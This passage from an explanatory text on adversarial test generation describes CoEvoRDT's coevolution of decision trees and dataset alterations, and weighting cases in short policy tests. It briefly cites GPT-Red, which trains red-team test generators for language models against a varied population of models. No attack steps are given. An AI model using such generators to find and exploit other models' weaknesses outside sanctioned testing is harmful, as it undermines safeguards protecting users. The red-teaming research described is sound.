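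Language-model developers now also train test generators against many models instead of one. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a varied population of models so that the generator wouldn't learn only the quirks of one.

### Trees and data that evolve together

*Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret* (Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk, 2023) presents CoEvoRDT, a small example in which both the policies and the test cases evolve. The policies are decision trees, which classify something through a series of simple questions about it, and the test cases are slightly altered versions of a dataset.

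The program uses random changes and recombination to alternately improve the trees and search for more damaging alterations. In every generation, it solves the game between the current trees and alterations and stores both equilibrium mixes in a "hall of fame". Later trees must also do well against the stored alterations, and later alterations against the stored trees. The hall of fame resembles the growing lists in double oracle, but the program is not guaranteed to find the best addition.

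If the program rated alterations by their average over all the trees, it could discard one that defeats only a few important trees. If it used only the best tree, all the alterations would target that tree and become useless against others. Żychowski and colleagues therefore rate alterations against the 20 best trees and the hall of fame. When progress stops, the program runs an extra search for alterations that defeat the best tree before it ends.

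CoEvoRDT beat four other methods on 13 of 20 datasets when the measure was accuracy under the worst alteration, and on all 20 when it was the largest regret. The regret result is less surprising given that the leading methods for building robust trees can't optimise regret directly.

### Generated cases in a short test

Most of these generators look for difficult test cases, but a short test needs cases that reproduce the target scores. In the three-policy example, suppose a generator creates a case on which A scores 0.6, B 0.5 and C 0.3. These are the target scores, so this case alone would be a perfect short test for the three policies, although it isn't especially hard.

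A developer could build a double-oracle version of RPOSST in which the tester searches for such cases and the adversary searches for badly misjudged policies. The adversary's search would require many runs, because finding the test error of a new policy means running it on the whole pool. In Gran Turismo, that takes 920 races per policy, so searching through 100 policies would take 92,000 races.

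The developer must also decide how much the generated cases count in the target weighting. If the target is the plain average, adding 54 deliberately difficult cases to a pool of 46 opponents gives the new cases 54% of the target weight. Basing their weights on how often such conditions occur in use would usually make more sense. A generated case can have a target weight of zero and still be part of the short test if policies' results on it closely match their target scores. With a large enough search, though, some case will match the tuning policies' target scores by chance, so the developer should check it on policies that were not used in the search.
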